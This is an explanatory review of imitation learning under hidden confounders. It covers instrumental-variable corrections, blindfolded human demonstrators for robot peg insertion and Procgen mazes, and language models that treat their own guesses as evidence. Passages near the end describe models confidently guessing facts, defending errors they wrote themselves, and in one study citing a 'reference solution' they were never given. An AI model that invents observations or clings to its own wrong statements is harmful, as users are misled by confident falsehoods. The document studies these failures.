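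The length of the noise is harder to justify, since Shao and colleagues concede that the data generally can't confirm it. They say that an overestimate is safe but weakens the instrument, and that statistical tests can sometimes detect a bad choice. An underestimate leaves some of the bias in place. If each gust in the quadcopter example affected three movements instead of two, using the position one step earlier as the instrument would give a slope of about −0.34, which is closer to the true −0.5 than the −0.16 from ordinary regression but still wrong. Using the position two steps earlier would give the right slope.

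Shao and colleagues measured the effect of an underestimate by generating noise that lasted ten steps and giving DML-IL a smaller number:

| Assumed length of the noise | 10 (correct) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on half-cheetah | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Score on ticket pricing | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

On the half-cheetah task, a moderate error had little effect, but the score then fell by half between six steps and five. On the ticket-pricing task, the score declined steadily from the start. A designer who was slightly wrong might therefore notice nothing or lose a third of the score, depending on the task.

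This is the only one of these tests that deliberately gave a method a wrong assumption. In the others, the researchers built environments that matched their assumptions. The noise in the ticket and robot tasks is an average over exactly k random draws, so it becomes independent after k steps by construction. The maze's compass influences nothing because the designers made it that way. Kumor and colleagues used real highway recordings, but they altered the data to fit their causal model. The experiments are good evidence that the corrections work when their assumptions hold. To find out how often designers get the assumptions right, someone would have to draw the diagram for a robot or driver whose environment they had not built and test the resulting policy there.

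## Peg insertion by a demonstrator who cannot see the hole

Designers rarely know everything that influenced a human demonstrator, but they can limit what the demonstrator sees. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people steer a robot arm to push a peg into a hole. A mask on the live video hid the hole's shape, so the demonstrators had to turn and nudge the peg until it slipped in. The learner then trained on the same video without the mask.

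### Ten pegs and a masked camera

The ten pegs included a circle, a star, an ellipse and a rectangle with a piece cut out, and each had its own board with one matching hole. Each attempt began with the gripper holding the peg 10 cm above the hole, at a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way, so nobody could memorise the right rotation. The demonstrators watched through two cameras on the robot's wrist. For each training shape, the researchers themselves recorded 400 insertions with a full view and then 400 with the mask. The learner was a recurrent network trained by behavioural cloning. It needed memory because a good search depends on which angles the robot has already tried.

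Averaged over five shapes, people took 72 steps (about 7 seconds) to insert a peg with a full view and 149 with the mask, which also made them turn the arm almost twice as far.

In one experiment, the learner trained on only the square and the star. The researchers also tried a cruder blindfold that put random noise over the whole image.

| What the demonstrator saw | Demonstrator's success | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
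|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Mild noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Stronger noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heaviest noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |

The researchers made 24 attempts per shape in their main experiment, and these percentages are consistent with the same number. If so, on the two new shapes the clone of the sighted demonstrator succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts and the clone of the masked one in 47, a difference far too large to be chance. With up to five training shapes, the masked demonstrations still gave better results on all ten pegs, though the advantage was greatest with the fewest training shapes.

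Other differences between the two sets of recordings may have contributed. The demonstrators knew what the study was about, and they had more practice by the time they wore the blindfold. The masked recordings also contain about twice as many steps. The sighted clone did worse even on the shapes it had trained on. Zisselman and colleagues attribute this to changes in lighting and small control errors that the sighted demonstrations don't cover. A demonstrator who has to search also records how to recover from a bad angle, so some of the benefit is probably protection against ordinary covariate shift.

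### Mazes, with and without locks

The second experiment used two games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. In the maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In the heist game, the player has to collect matching keys to open a series of coloured locks and reach a gem. Twenty volunteers each played 200 levels of both games twice, once seeing the whole level and once seeing only a small area around their character. This gave 4,000 recordings per game for each view. The learner always saw the whole level. The researchers trained each network with ten random seeds.

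On the training levels of both games, the two kinds of clone came close to the maximum score. On new levels, the clone of the limited-view players kept improving during training, while the clone of the full-view players got slightly worse. Zisselman and colleagues published these results only as curves, but they give exact scores for a smaller version of the maze experiment:

| Demonstrator's view | Training levels | Recordings | Total steps | Score on new levels |
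|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 ± 0.29 |
| Full, with extra recordings | 100 | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 ± 0.30 |
| Limited | 100 | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 ± 0.47 |

Finding the cheese scores 10 and anything else scores 0, so the limited-view clone solved about 64% of new levels and the full-view clone about 34%. The second row is relevant to the objection that searching simply produces more data. The full-view clone hardly improved when it was given slightly more steps than the limited-view clone had. In earlier work by Mediratta and colleagues, a clone scored only 4.46 after training on a million steps from a skilled program across 200 levels. The peg experiment did not control for the number of steps.

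### The information bound

Zisselman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a clone falls short of the best policy on new tasks. Leaving out constants, it is:

```
average shortfall  ≲  R × H × [ expert's error  +  training error
                                 +  √( I × |A| × log(|A|/δ) / m )
                                 +  log( |Π| × m/δ ) / n ]
```

m is the number of tasks demonstrated and n is the number of recordings of each. I is the mutual information between the task and whatever the demonstrator has in mind when choosing an action, which measures how much the demonstrator knows about this particular task. R is the most reward an episode can give, H is the length of an episode, |A| is the number of possible actions, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

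The square-root term covers generalisation to new tasks. Suppose there are 16 equally likely holes. A demonstrator who can tell them all apart has 4 bits of information, and one who can only tell which half of the list the hole is in has 1 bit. With five demonstrated holes, √(I/m) is 0.89 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The better-informed demonstrator would need to demonstrate 20 holes to reduce the term to 0.45. Recording the same five holes more often wouldn't help, because that raises n and leaves m unchanged. The maze results fit this, since doubling the recordings of the same 100 levels added only 0.3 points.

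A demonstrator who can't see the hole has to use much the same search for every shape, so demonstrations with a few shapes are enough to show that search. If the demonstrator can see the hole, they can respond to each shape differently, and a learner that has seen only two shapes has no example of the right response to a third.

The proof assumes a fixed list of possible actions and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so it suits the games better than a robot arm that can move by any amount. The researchers counted steps and measured how varied the movements were, but they didn't measure I, so their results agree with the direction of the bound but don't test the square root. The mask doesn't reduce I to zero, because a demonstrator who feels the peg catch on an edge learns something about the hole.

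### What the blindfold costs

The bound also contains the expert's own error, which a blindfold can increase. If a task rewards only success, a demonstrator who always succeeds has no error, however long it takes, as was the case with the masked hole. Under the heaviest noise, however, the demonstrators failed 42% of the time, and their clone did worse than the sighted clone on both training shapes. More recordings or tasks can't reduce the expert's error. If a blindfold lowers the square-root term from 0.4 to 0.2, the bound improves only if the expert's error rises by less than 0.2.

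The heaviest noise led to more varied movements than the mild noise but produced much worse clones, so more searching doesn't always make demonstrations better. A blindfold needs to be strong enough to make people explore without leaving them wandering almost at random. Zisselman and colleagues say that each domain may need its own blindfold, and they leave open how to find the right strength.

A clone also takes extra time, because it copies the demonstrator's search along with the insertion. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) measured how much wasted movement a robot picks up from its demonstrators. They trained four policies to move a block, replacing up to 80% of the clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance, and the time to finish rose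 from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds. The team recommends removing such detours but keeping movements that gather information. If a robot's cameras show the hole clearly, searching for it by touch may be partly a detour.

Restricting the view also makes demonstrating harder. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) calls it cumbersome and unnatural to make operators look through a robot's wrist cameras. Its method instead starts from imperfect demonstrations and improves on them with reinforcement learning, using privileged information during training to evaluate the policy.

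### From generalisation to confounding

Zisselman and colleagues present their method as a way to generalise to new tasks, not as a remedy for hidden confounders. The connection to confounding is an inference. If the demonstrator has to discover a fact, the recording includes the search that revealed it. In symbols, with h for the history that the recording contains up to that point:

```
Expert knows θ in advance:       P(a | θ, h)  differs from  P(a | h)
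Demonstrator has to find θ:      P(a | θ, h)  =  P(a | h)
```

The equality in the second line removed the confounder from the padlock model's own games. Here the equality holds from the start, so the learner doesn't need to practice or have an expert supply action labels for DAgger.

The two-box game shows the effect if the player may open the second box after finding a frog in the first. An expert with a tip never finds the frog, but a demonstrator without a tip finds it in half of the games and then opens the other box. A clone of this demonstrator correctly assigns its first pick a 1/2 chance of success, and it always gets the prize, after 1.5 openings on average.

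Keeping only successful recordings can weaken the equality, because lucky guesses then look like knowledge. Zisselman and colleagues discarded unsuccessful maze games, but this probably removed few of them, since the limited-view players needed 52 steps on average and had 500 available.

The connection to the peg experiment is looser, because there the learner sees more than the masked demonstrator. Even the sighted demonstrator had little information the learner lacked, apart from fine detail lost when the researchers shrank the images. Confounding therefore can't explain much of the sighted clone's failure. In the box game with glass boxes, a clone of the informed expert finds the prize after opening one box, while a clone of the blindfolded demonstrator still opens 1.5 on average, because the choice of box in its recordings is unrelated to the visible prize.

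If confounding were the only concern, the sighted demonstrator should have been the better teacher. The masked demonstrator taught better because two shapes were too few to learn how insertion depends on how the hole looks. With enough shapes, the sighted demonstrator's clone might catch up and work faster, but the experiment used no more than five.

*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) suggests that designers should choose the demonstrator's view and the learner's inputs together. In the study, novices operated a multi-fingered robot hand to place a mug. Among the novice conditions, one set of demonstrations gave the weakest results when the policy observed a 3D scan of the scene, but the strongest when it observed a few key points on the hand and the object.

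### A block outside the camera's view

The Maniformer team ran a more direct test of the inference, with a fact that the learner really couldn't see. A block lay outside the robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer arm. The team collected demonstrations in three ways, used each set to fine-tune the same general-purpose robot model, and ran 30 trials per set:

| How the operator chose an arm | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
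|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view and made the robot lean over to look first | 100% | 60% |

The first two policies chose the correct arm no more often than chance. Giving the operator the robot's view made little difference as long as the operator knew the correct arm from another source. A blindfold must therefore keep the demonstrator from knowing the correct arm by any means, including memory. The third policy learned to look before choosing. Assuming a trial could succeed only with the correct arm, the three policies completed 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 of the trials in which they chose it, so the improvement came from choosing the right arm and not from better handling of the block.

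This is one task on one robot model, and it shows missing information more clearly than self-delusion, because a policy that guesses an arm is right half the time whether or not it then treats that guess as evidence of which arm is correct. *Vision in Action* (2025) applies the same principle to a two-armed robot. Its operators wear a virtual-reality headset that shows them what the robot sees, so the recordings include the head movements they make to find things.

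### Recordings of an expert who experiments

If recordings can teach a robot to look before it acts, they might also teach the more general skill of running experiments to find out how an unfamiliar system works. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this with a system of five variables, A to E. In each episode, a new causal graph determines which variables influence which others and how strongly. The agent first has five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and observe the effect on the others. It is then told which variable to maximise and earns a reward equal to that variable's value after it acts.

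The recorded expert starts with a randomly chosen variable, works through all five in order, and uses the results to choose the best action for the goal. The learner is a transformer trained only by behavioural cloning.

The researchers never let D influence E in the training data, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D, or on another variable that acted through D. To raise E, the agent had to discover D's influence on E in its own experiments and then use it.

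The formal argument for why this can work divides an episode into two parts:

```
Experiment:   do(X₁), do(X₂), …, do(Xₙ)     the same routine for every graph
Use:          do(the best Xᵢ for the goal)  depends on the graph only through the results above
```

The agent can easily copy the first part because it doesn't depend on the graph. Once the agent has carried it out, the history contains everything needed for the second part, so the rest is ordinary prediction from visible inputs. This argument rules out only an obstacle in principle, and a network could still fail to interpret results unlike any in its training data.

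In the experiment, the agent earned close to the maximum reward in the test episodes. Its choices matched the expert's more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the goal variable its highest value, or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with the goal. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

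As in the maze game, variety in the training data mattered. The full set covered 1,277 different graph structures. With 428 structures the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly on new links and got worse as training went on.

Lampinen and colleagues also used a task in which objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined the reward, but nobody could observe directly which one. The expert would make an object unique in one property, pick it up and see whether it earned a reward. Cloned agents learned this strategy and applied it to new combinations of features, but they learned it much more readily when they also trained to predict verbal explanations of each result.

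### Why informed experts still mislead

Lampinen and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that of Ortega and colleagues, who concluded that recordings of an expert are not, in general, enough to learn to act in the expert's place. The two cases differ in what the expert knew. Lampinen and colleagues' expert begins each episode without using any knowledge of the graph, and its final choice depends on the graph only through recorded results. The earlier equality therefore holds at every step, and a perfect clone has no reason to treat its own choice of variable as evidence about the graph.

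An expert who already knew the graph would skip the experiments and set the best variable at once. A clone of that expert would have to guess which variable to set, and could then stick with its guess, as in the five-armed bandit. Lampinen and colleagues came close to testing part of this when they removed the experiments from both training and testing. The agents did much worse, even on the kinds of graph they had trained on. Letting them watch the variables change without intervening helped a little, but they still did far worse than agents that could experiment.

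Passive training can therefore teach an agent how to experiment, but the agent must still run the experiments itself when it encounters a new system. Lampinen and colleagues add that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. They expect agents that also train on their own interactions to develop more reliable strategies.

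## Language models that take their own words as evidence

Language models learn from text whose writers usually knew more than they wrote down. Someone who names a research paper's author may have the paper open, but the text records only the name. The writer's knowledge is the hidden variable θ, and each word is an action. A model trained to predict such text learns to treat a confident statement as evidence that the writer had good grounds for it. It can then treat its own statements the same way, even when they were guesses.

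### One generated word in a dialogue

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has to answer a question about a research paper and doesn't know who wrote it. It guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, and the model continues as though Maxwell were the author.

Ortega and colleagues write down the smallest version of the problem. A user supplies the first word x₁, the model generates the second word x₂, the user supplies the third word x₃, and the model must predict the fourth. Its prediction depends on its belief about θ:

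```
Conditioning:   P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃)      ∝   P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)
Intervening:    P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)  ∝   P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)
```

The correct belief leaves out the factor for the word the model generated. It keeps the factors for both of the user's words, including the third word, which may be a reaction to the second.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose ten people are equally likely to have written the paper. People who discuss it name the right author 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. Users object 50% of the time when the model names the wrong author and 5% of the time when it names the right one. The model picks Maxwell at random, and the user objects.

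| Belief that Maxwell is the author | Before the guess | After the guess | After the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 10% | 91% | 50% |
| Intervening | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The objection is strong evidence against Maxwell, but if the model conditions on its own guess as evidence, the objection only cancels out that guess. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation of this kind. A fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, and the customer says the menu has tacos instead. The assistant agrees, but says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

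Training a model to treat words as evidence only when the user typed them is laborious, because the model must also track who produced each word. With three words that can each take two values, there are 8 possible histories for an ordinary predictor but 64 for one that also tracks sources. Chat formats provide the needed label by marking whose turn it is. But in the conversations the model is trained to imitate, a person or a stronger model wrote the assistant's turns too, so the assistant label still marks text by an informed writer.

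As in the bandit, the error does little harm when the responses, here the user's words, reveal most of what matters.

### Confidence copied from better-informed writers

A cloned language model can be overconfident even before it conditions on any of its own output. To predict text by a writer whose knowledge it lacks, the model averages over what the writer might know. Sampling from that average amounts to guessing the missing fact and then writing as confidently as someone who had looked it up.

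The opposite happens when the model knows more than the writers. In the invented example below, each question has four possible answers. Writers give the right answer if they know it and otherwise write "I don't know", and the clone matches their habits exactly.

| Writers who know the answer | Does the model know it? | Clone answers correctly | Clone answers wrongly | Clone writes "I don't know" |
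|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | No, all four look equally likely | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% |
| 20% | Yes | 20% | 0% | 80% |

In the first row, the model should admit ignorance every time, but it does so only as often as the writers did. In the second row, it withholds answers it could have given. A clone likewise asks questions and looks things up as often as the demonstrator did, which is too rarely if the demonstrator knew more than the clone and needlessly often if the demonstrator knew less.

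Imitation can mislead a model even when no facts are missing from the record. People who are good at mental arithmetic rarely use a calculator, and a model that imitates them will copy this habit even if it is bad at arithmetic. The resulting errors are easy to miss because the output doesn't show which statements are based on guesses.

Treating a model's past words as interventions would stop it from becoming more confident after it gives an answer. Its first answer would still be as confident as an informed expert's, because the interventional policy also mixes the behaviour of informed experts. To learn to write "I don't know", a model needs examples from writers who lacked the same information, or a reward that penalizes confident guessing.

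### Hallucination as ordinary statistical error

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain hallucinations without reference to hidden confounders. They asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

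Their argument compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. The test for that task contains valid statements and random errors in equal numbers. Any language model can take the test by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability, and its score there limits how well it can write:

```
share of generated text that is wrong   ≥   2 × (error rate on the test)  −  (small corrections)
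```

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge a date it never saw in training. The error rate on such facts is at least the share that appears exactly once in the training data, with small corrections. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

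The corrections are small only for a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objective pushes models towards calibration. They also point out that errors are avoidable, since a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is a poor model of human text.

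Later training could teach a model to abstain, and here they blame the grading. Of ten widely used benchmarks that they examined, nine mark each answer simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit. Under such marking, a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with these marks:

```
correct answer: 1        "I don't know": 0        wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)
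```

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

Kalai and colleagues play down the idea that an unlucky opening forces a model into falsehood. They note that people also produce one word at a time and that any distribution over whole documents implies a distribution over the next word. This is a sound point about text that a model writes alone, because a model that has perfectly learned the distribution of human documents will reproduce exactly that distribution when it samples word by word. An informed writer might produce a document that names Maxwell and then builds on the name.

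The point no longer holds when something outside the text responds to the model. A perfect model of restaurant conversations would offer cheeseburgers as often as real restaurants do, but this customer is ordering from a particular menu. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that are the same for everyone, which a model with enough data could learn. Today's menu and the user's intentions differ from one conversation to the next, so no amount of training text can supply them. By that standard, the Maxwell guess starts as a lack of data, and self-delusion begins only when the model treats the guess as evidence.

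Existing calibration results don't test for self-delusion either. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. But the charts cover the probability of a single answer letter, and self-delusion would show up only in what the model predicts after giving that answer.

### The same error from the user and from the model

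A more direct test puts identical words in the user's turn and in the model's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with 14 open models that had no special training in step-by-step reasoning. In one condition, the user's message contained a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the mistake stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

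```
blind spot  =  1  −  (accuracy after an error in its own turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)
```

The average blind spot was 64.5% across trivial sums, school mathematics with planted errors, and faulty solutions from real models. The models could correct the same error when a user made it, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

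Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the median example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in the first and 170 in the second. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from the first set. The table also includes a model that DeepSeek made from the same base by training it to imitate 600,000 reasoning traces.

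| Blind spot | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After 5,306 examples | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 83% | 9% | 49% |
| School mathematics, planted errors | 97% | 35% | 13% |
| Faulty solutions from real models | 89% | 21% | 1% |

These results fit self-delusion in one respect. In polished demonstrations, the assistant is nearly always right, while users are often mistaken. A model that fits those frequencies will treat text in the assistant's turn as reliable, including text it wrote itself. Explaining the results by missing corrections and explaining them by misplaced trust are therefore two ways of describing the same data.

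But a question like 1 + 1 involves no hidden information, and the model can work out the answer. Its failure on trivial questions is therefore more like the policy that copies the brake light than the five-armed bandit. Tsui's design also can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears, because an error in the user's message always comes before a fresh reply.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) varied the supposed author of an answer. A model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick with it. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The tested model then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, an insignificant difference. Correct updating would give roughly the reverse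 pattern, because only the other model's answer is new evidence. A model might still have some reason to keep its own answer if that answer sums up work it can't repeat.

Neither experiment shows what share of hallucinations comes from self-delusion. The nearest figure comes from Tsui, who tested models on errors they had made unprompted in mathematics and factual questions. They caught 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors once a user presented them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors a model had the knowledge to catch. The rest could come from ignorance, which Kalai and colleagues' account covers. The evidence suggests that self-delusion better explains why models defend and elaborate false statements than why they first make them.

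### Training on the model's own outputs

Douglas and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further, should weaken the delusion for the same reason that retraining does in the padlock game. As in the game, the judgement must come from outside the model, such as from a user, a unit test or a checked answer.

Nobody appears to have measured this delusion in a large language model before and after such training. The closest evidence is that reasoning models, many of which learned by reinforcement learning, have small or even negative blind spots. The old habit can survive the training, as it does in the Qwen3 models, each of which can answer with or without explicit reasoning. After an error in its own turn, the 14-billion-parameter version reached the right answer 84% of the time with reasoning and 12% without.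 Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 87%.

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically train a model to express its uncertainty accurately. A reward or benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. Charts in Kalai and colleagues' paper show that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

On-policy distillation is another way of training on a model's own text. The student writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for the next word at every point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher model in place of the human expert. The method gives feedback on every word, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward at the end.

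On-policy training is not the only remedy. DeepSeek's version of Llama learned by plain cloning, but from traces whose author had to find the answer and sometimes made mistakes along the way. Like the blindfolded demonstrator's attempts with the peg, those traces record the search.

### When cloning is enough

Theory has given some reason to doubt that interactive training is needed at all. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that cloning can match the best interactive methods, a result that Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate and then limit. Suppose that the expert's policy is one of a finite list Π of candidates, and that the learner picks the candidate that makes n recordings most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants:

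```
D          ≲   log( |Π| / δ ) / n
shortfall  ≲   R × D                 (for a deterministic expert)
```

D is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's episodes differ from the expert's, and R is the most reward an episode can give. Unlike the older bound of T²ε, this bound does not include the length of the episode. The improvement comes from treating each recording as a whole. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole episode, so the usual training objective already fits whole episodes.

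The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which is called realizability, and that the environment responds to the learner as it did to the expert. A hidden variable always violates one of these assumptions, depending on what counts as the state. If the state in the box game includes the prize's location, the expert's policy depends on something the learner can't see, so the learner can't represent it. If the state includes only what is visible, a clone that opens each box half the time reproduces the recorded choices perfectly, but it finds the prize only half as often as the expert, which violates the second assumption. Sriraman and colleagues cite a human demonstrator with more senses than the robot as a typical case where realizability fails.

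Their own result concerns another departure from the ideal, an expert who makes random mistakes. At each step, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts according to some noise distribution. The learner wants to match the good policy. From recordings alone, the number it needs grows in proportion to

```
1 / (1 − η)^(H + 2)        H = the number of steps
```

For 100 steps, this factor is about 2.8 if η is 1%, and about 46,000 if η is 10%. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. If the learner acts and the noisy expert labels its steps, the requirement grows only polynomially with H. Each expert mistake then affects a single label, whereas a mistake in a recording can affect every step after it.

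They tested this on adding 31 numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, with the working written out. With a perfect expert, cloning learned fastest. They then gave the expert a 20% chance of error at each token and made every token after its first error random. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions. A variant in which the student always wrote its most probable next token reached perfect accuracy.

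On school mathematics problems, every interactive method beat cloning even without added noise. The student there had about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher, so it may have been unable to represent the teacher's policy. None of these tests includes a fact that the expert knows and the learner doesn't.

### Cloning answers written with the solution in view

Other researchers created that situation for language models, usually hoping to improve training. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard mathematics problems, with different amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

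| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the model by cloning on 800 correct answers. One set came from the model working alone, and the other from the model with the full solution in view. The training text did not include the solutions themselves. The scores below are percentages on four mathematics tests.

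| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Written alone | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every training answer was correct, and the same model had written all of them, so neither wrong answers nor a stronger author explains the drop. The student copied the style of a writer that already knew the answer. The second set of answers was also about six times shorter, so length alone may explain some of the drop. Kim and colleagues tested the role of doubt separately by penalising the ten words during reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than with the answer-seeing teacher described below.

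### Teachers that see the answer

On-policy self-distillation uses the same idea without cloning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the method, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher also sees a reference solution, and it supplies probabilities for each word the student wrote. This needs no larger model, and early work reported accuracy comparable to reinforcement learning with far fewer generated tokens.

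Because the student writes the text, its earlier words carry no false evidence about the solution. This is in effect Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching. But the labels still come from someone who knows the answer, so they have the defect seen in the corner-finding game, where an informed teacher never showed the student how to search.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, express the student's difficulty as a sum:

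```
training loss   =   distance from the average teacher   +   I( next word ; solution | problem, text so far )
```

Here the mutual information I measures how much the teacher's next word depends on the solution. The student can't reduce this term by reasoning better. If the teacher knows which of two boxes holds the prize, the best a student can do is give each box probability 1/2, which leaves a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) in every game. The student can lower the loss further only by memorising which box was right in each training game, which doesn't help in a new game. Yang and colleagues argue that continued training pushes the student towards this kind of memorising.

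In their experiment, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the student also increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never been given. In one published answer, the model did a calculation, wrote that the reference solution gave a different result, and began to recheck its work. This is a case of self-delusion, because the model made up an observation and then used it as evidence against its own calculation.

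The habit may have a simpler cause than the mutual information. Every teacher prompt contains a reference solution, whatever its content, so the average teacher tends to mention one. A student that matched the average teacher perfectly would also mention one and guess its content.

Kim and colleagues found the same decline on unfamiliar problems. Self-distillation with the full solution in view cut their 7-billion-parameter model's score by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while reinforcement learning on correct answers raised both scores slightly. *CEPO* (2026) reports that two self-distillation methods of this kind left models scoring lower than before training on four of five benchmarks.

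The method does work in some settings. It did better than reinforcement learning on a chemistry set with only six question types, and models trained with it learned quickly when Kim and colleagues used 128 mathematics problems or fewer. A model that repeatedly sees the same kinds of problem has less need to search. Kim and colleagues also note strong results for agents that act in an environment. For example, in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher receives a stronger model's tool calls but not its reasoning. An environment that responds to each action can reveal what the student lacks, which would fit the bandit results, but these studies did not test that explanation.

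Giving the teacher more information doesn't reliably improve its guidance. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) started from about 150 points at which a model had made an error, and let either the student or a teacher that could see the answer choose how to continue. The teacher's choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but raised it by only 0.7 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and lowered it by 1.2 for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found, across ten models, that extra context can widen the gap between teacher and student without making the supervision more useful. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) trained a model away from a teacher that saw a correct solution, and this brought out step-by-step thinking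 in a mode that normally suppresses it.

Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. For example, a driving policy with only a camera can learn from a teacher that knows the exact layout of the scene, because the image shows the layout. Robert and Qader rank a bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, but say the evidence for their ranking is partial. One comparison they cite, in which a stronger model taught a weaker one, supports the ranking. Showing the teacher the final answer gave a score of 59.5, compared with 63.0 with no extra information and 71.3 with step-by-step hints. But in self-distillation, Kim and colleagues found that the full reasoning did more damage than the solution without it.

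Two remedies change how the privileged information enters training. Yang and colleagues used a check of the answer to determine whether to make each word more or less likely, and used the teacher only to set the size of the change. Their model scored an average of 4.69 points higher than the original on five benchmarks that combine images and text. Kara and Ersoy, whose work Robert and Qader describe, replaced the reference solution with a critique that repeats the student's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones. This beat the reference solution by 5.27 points. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities only where the student had gone wrong, whereas the reference solution changed them at every word.
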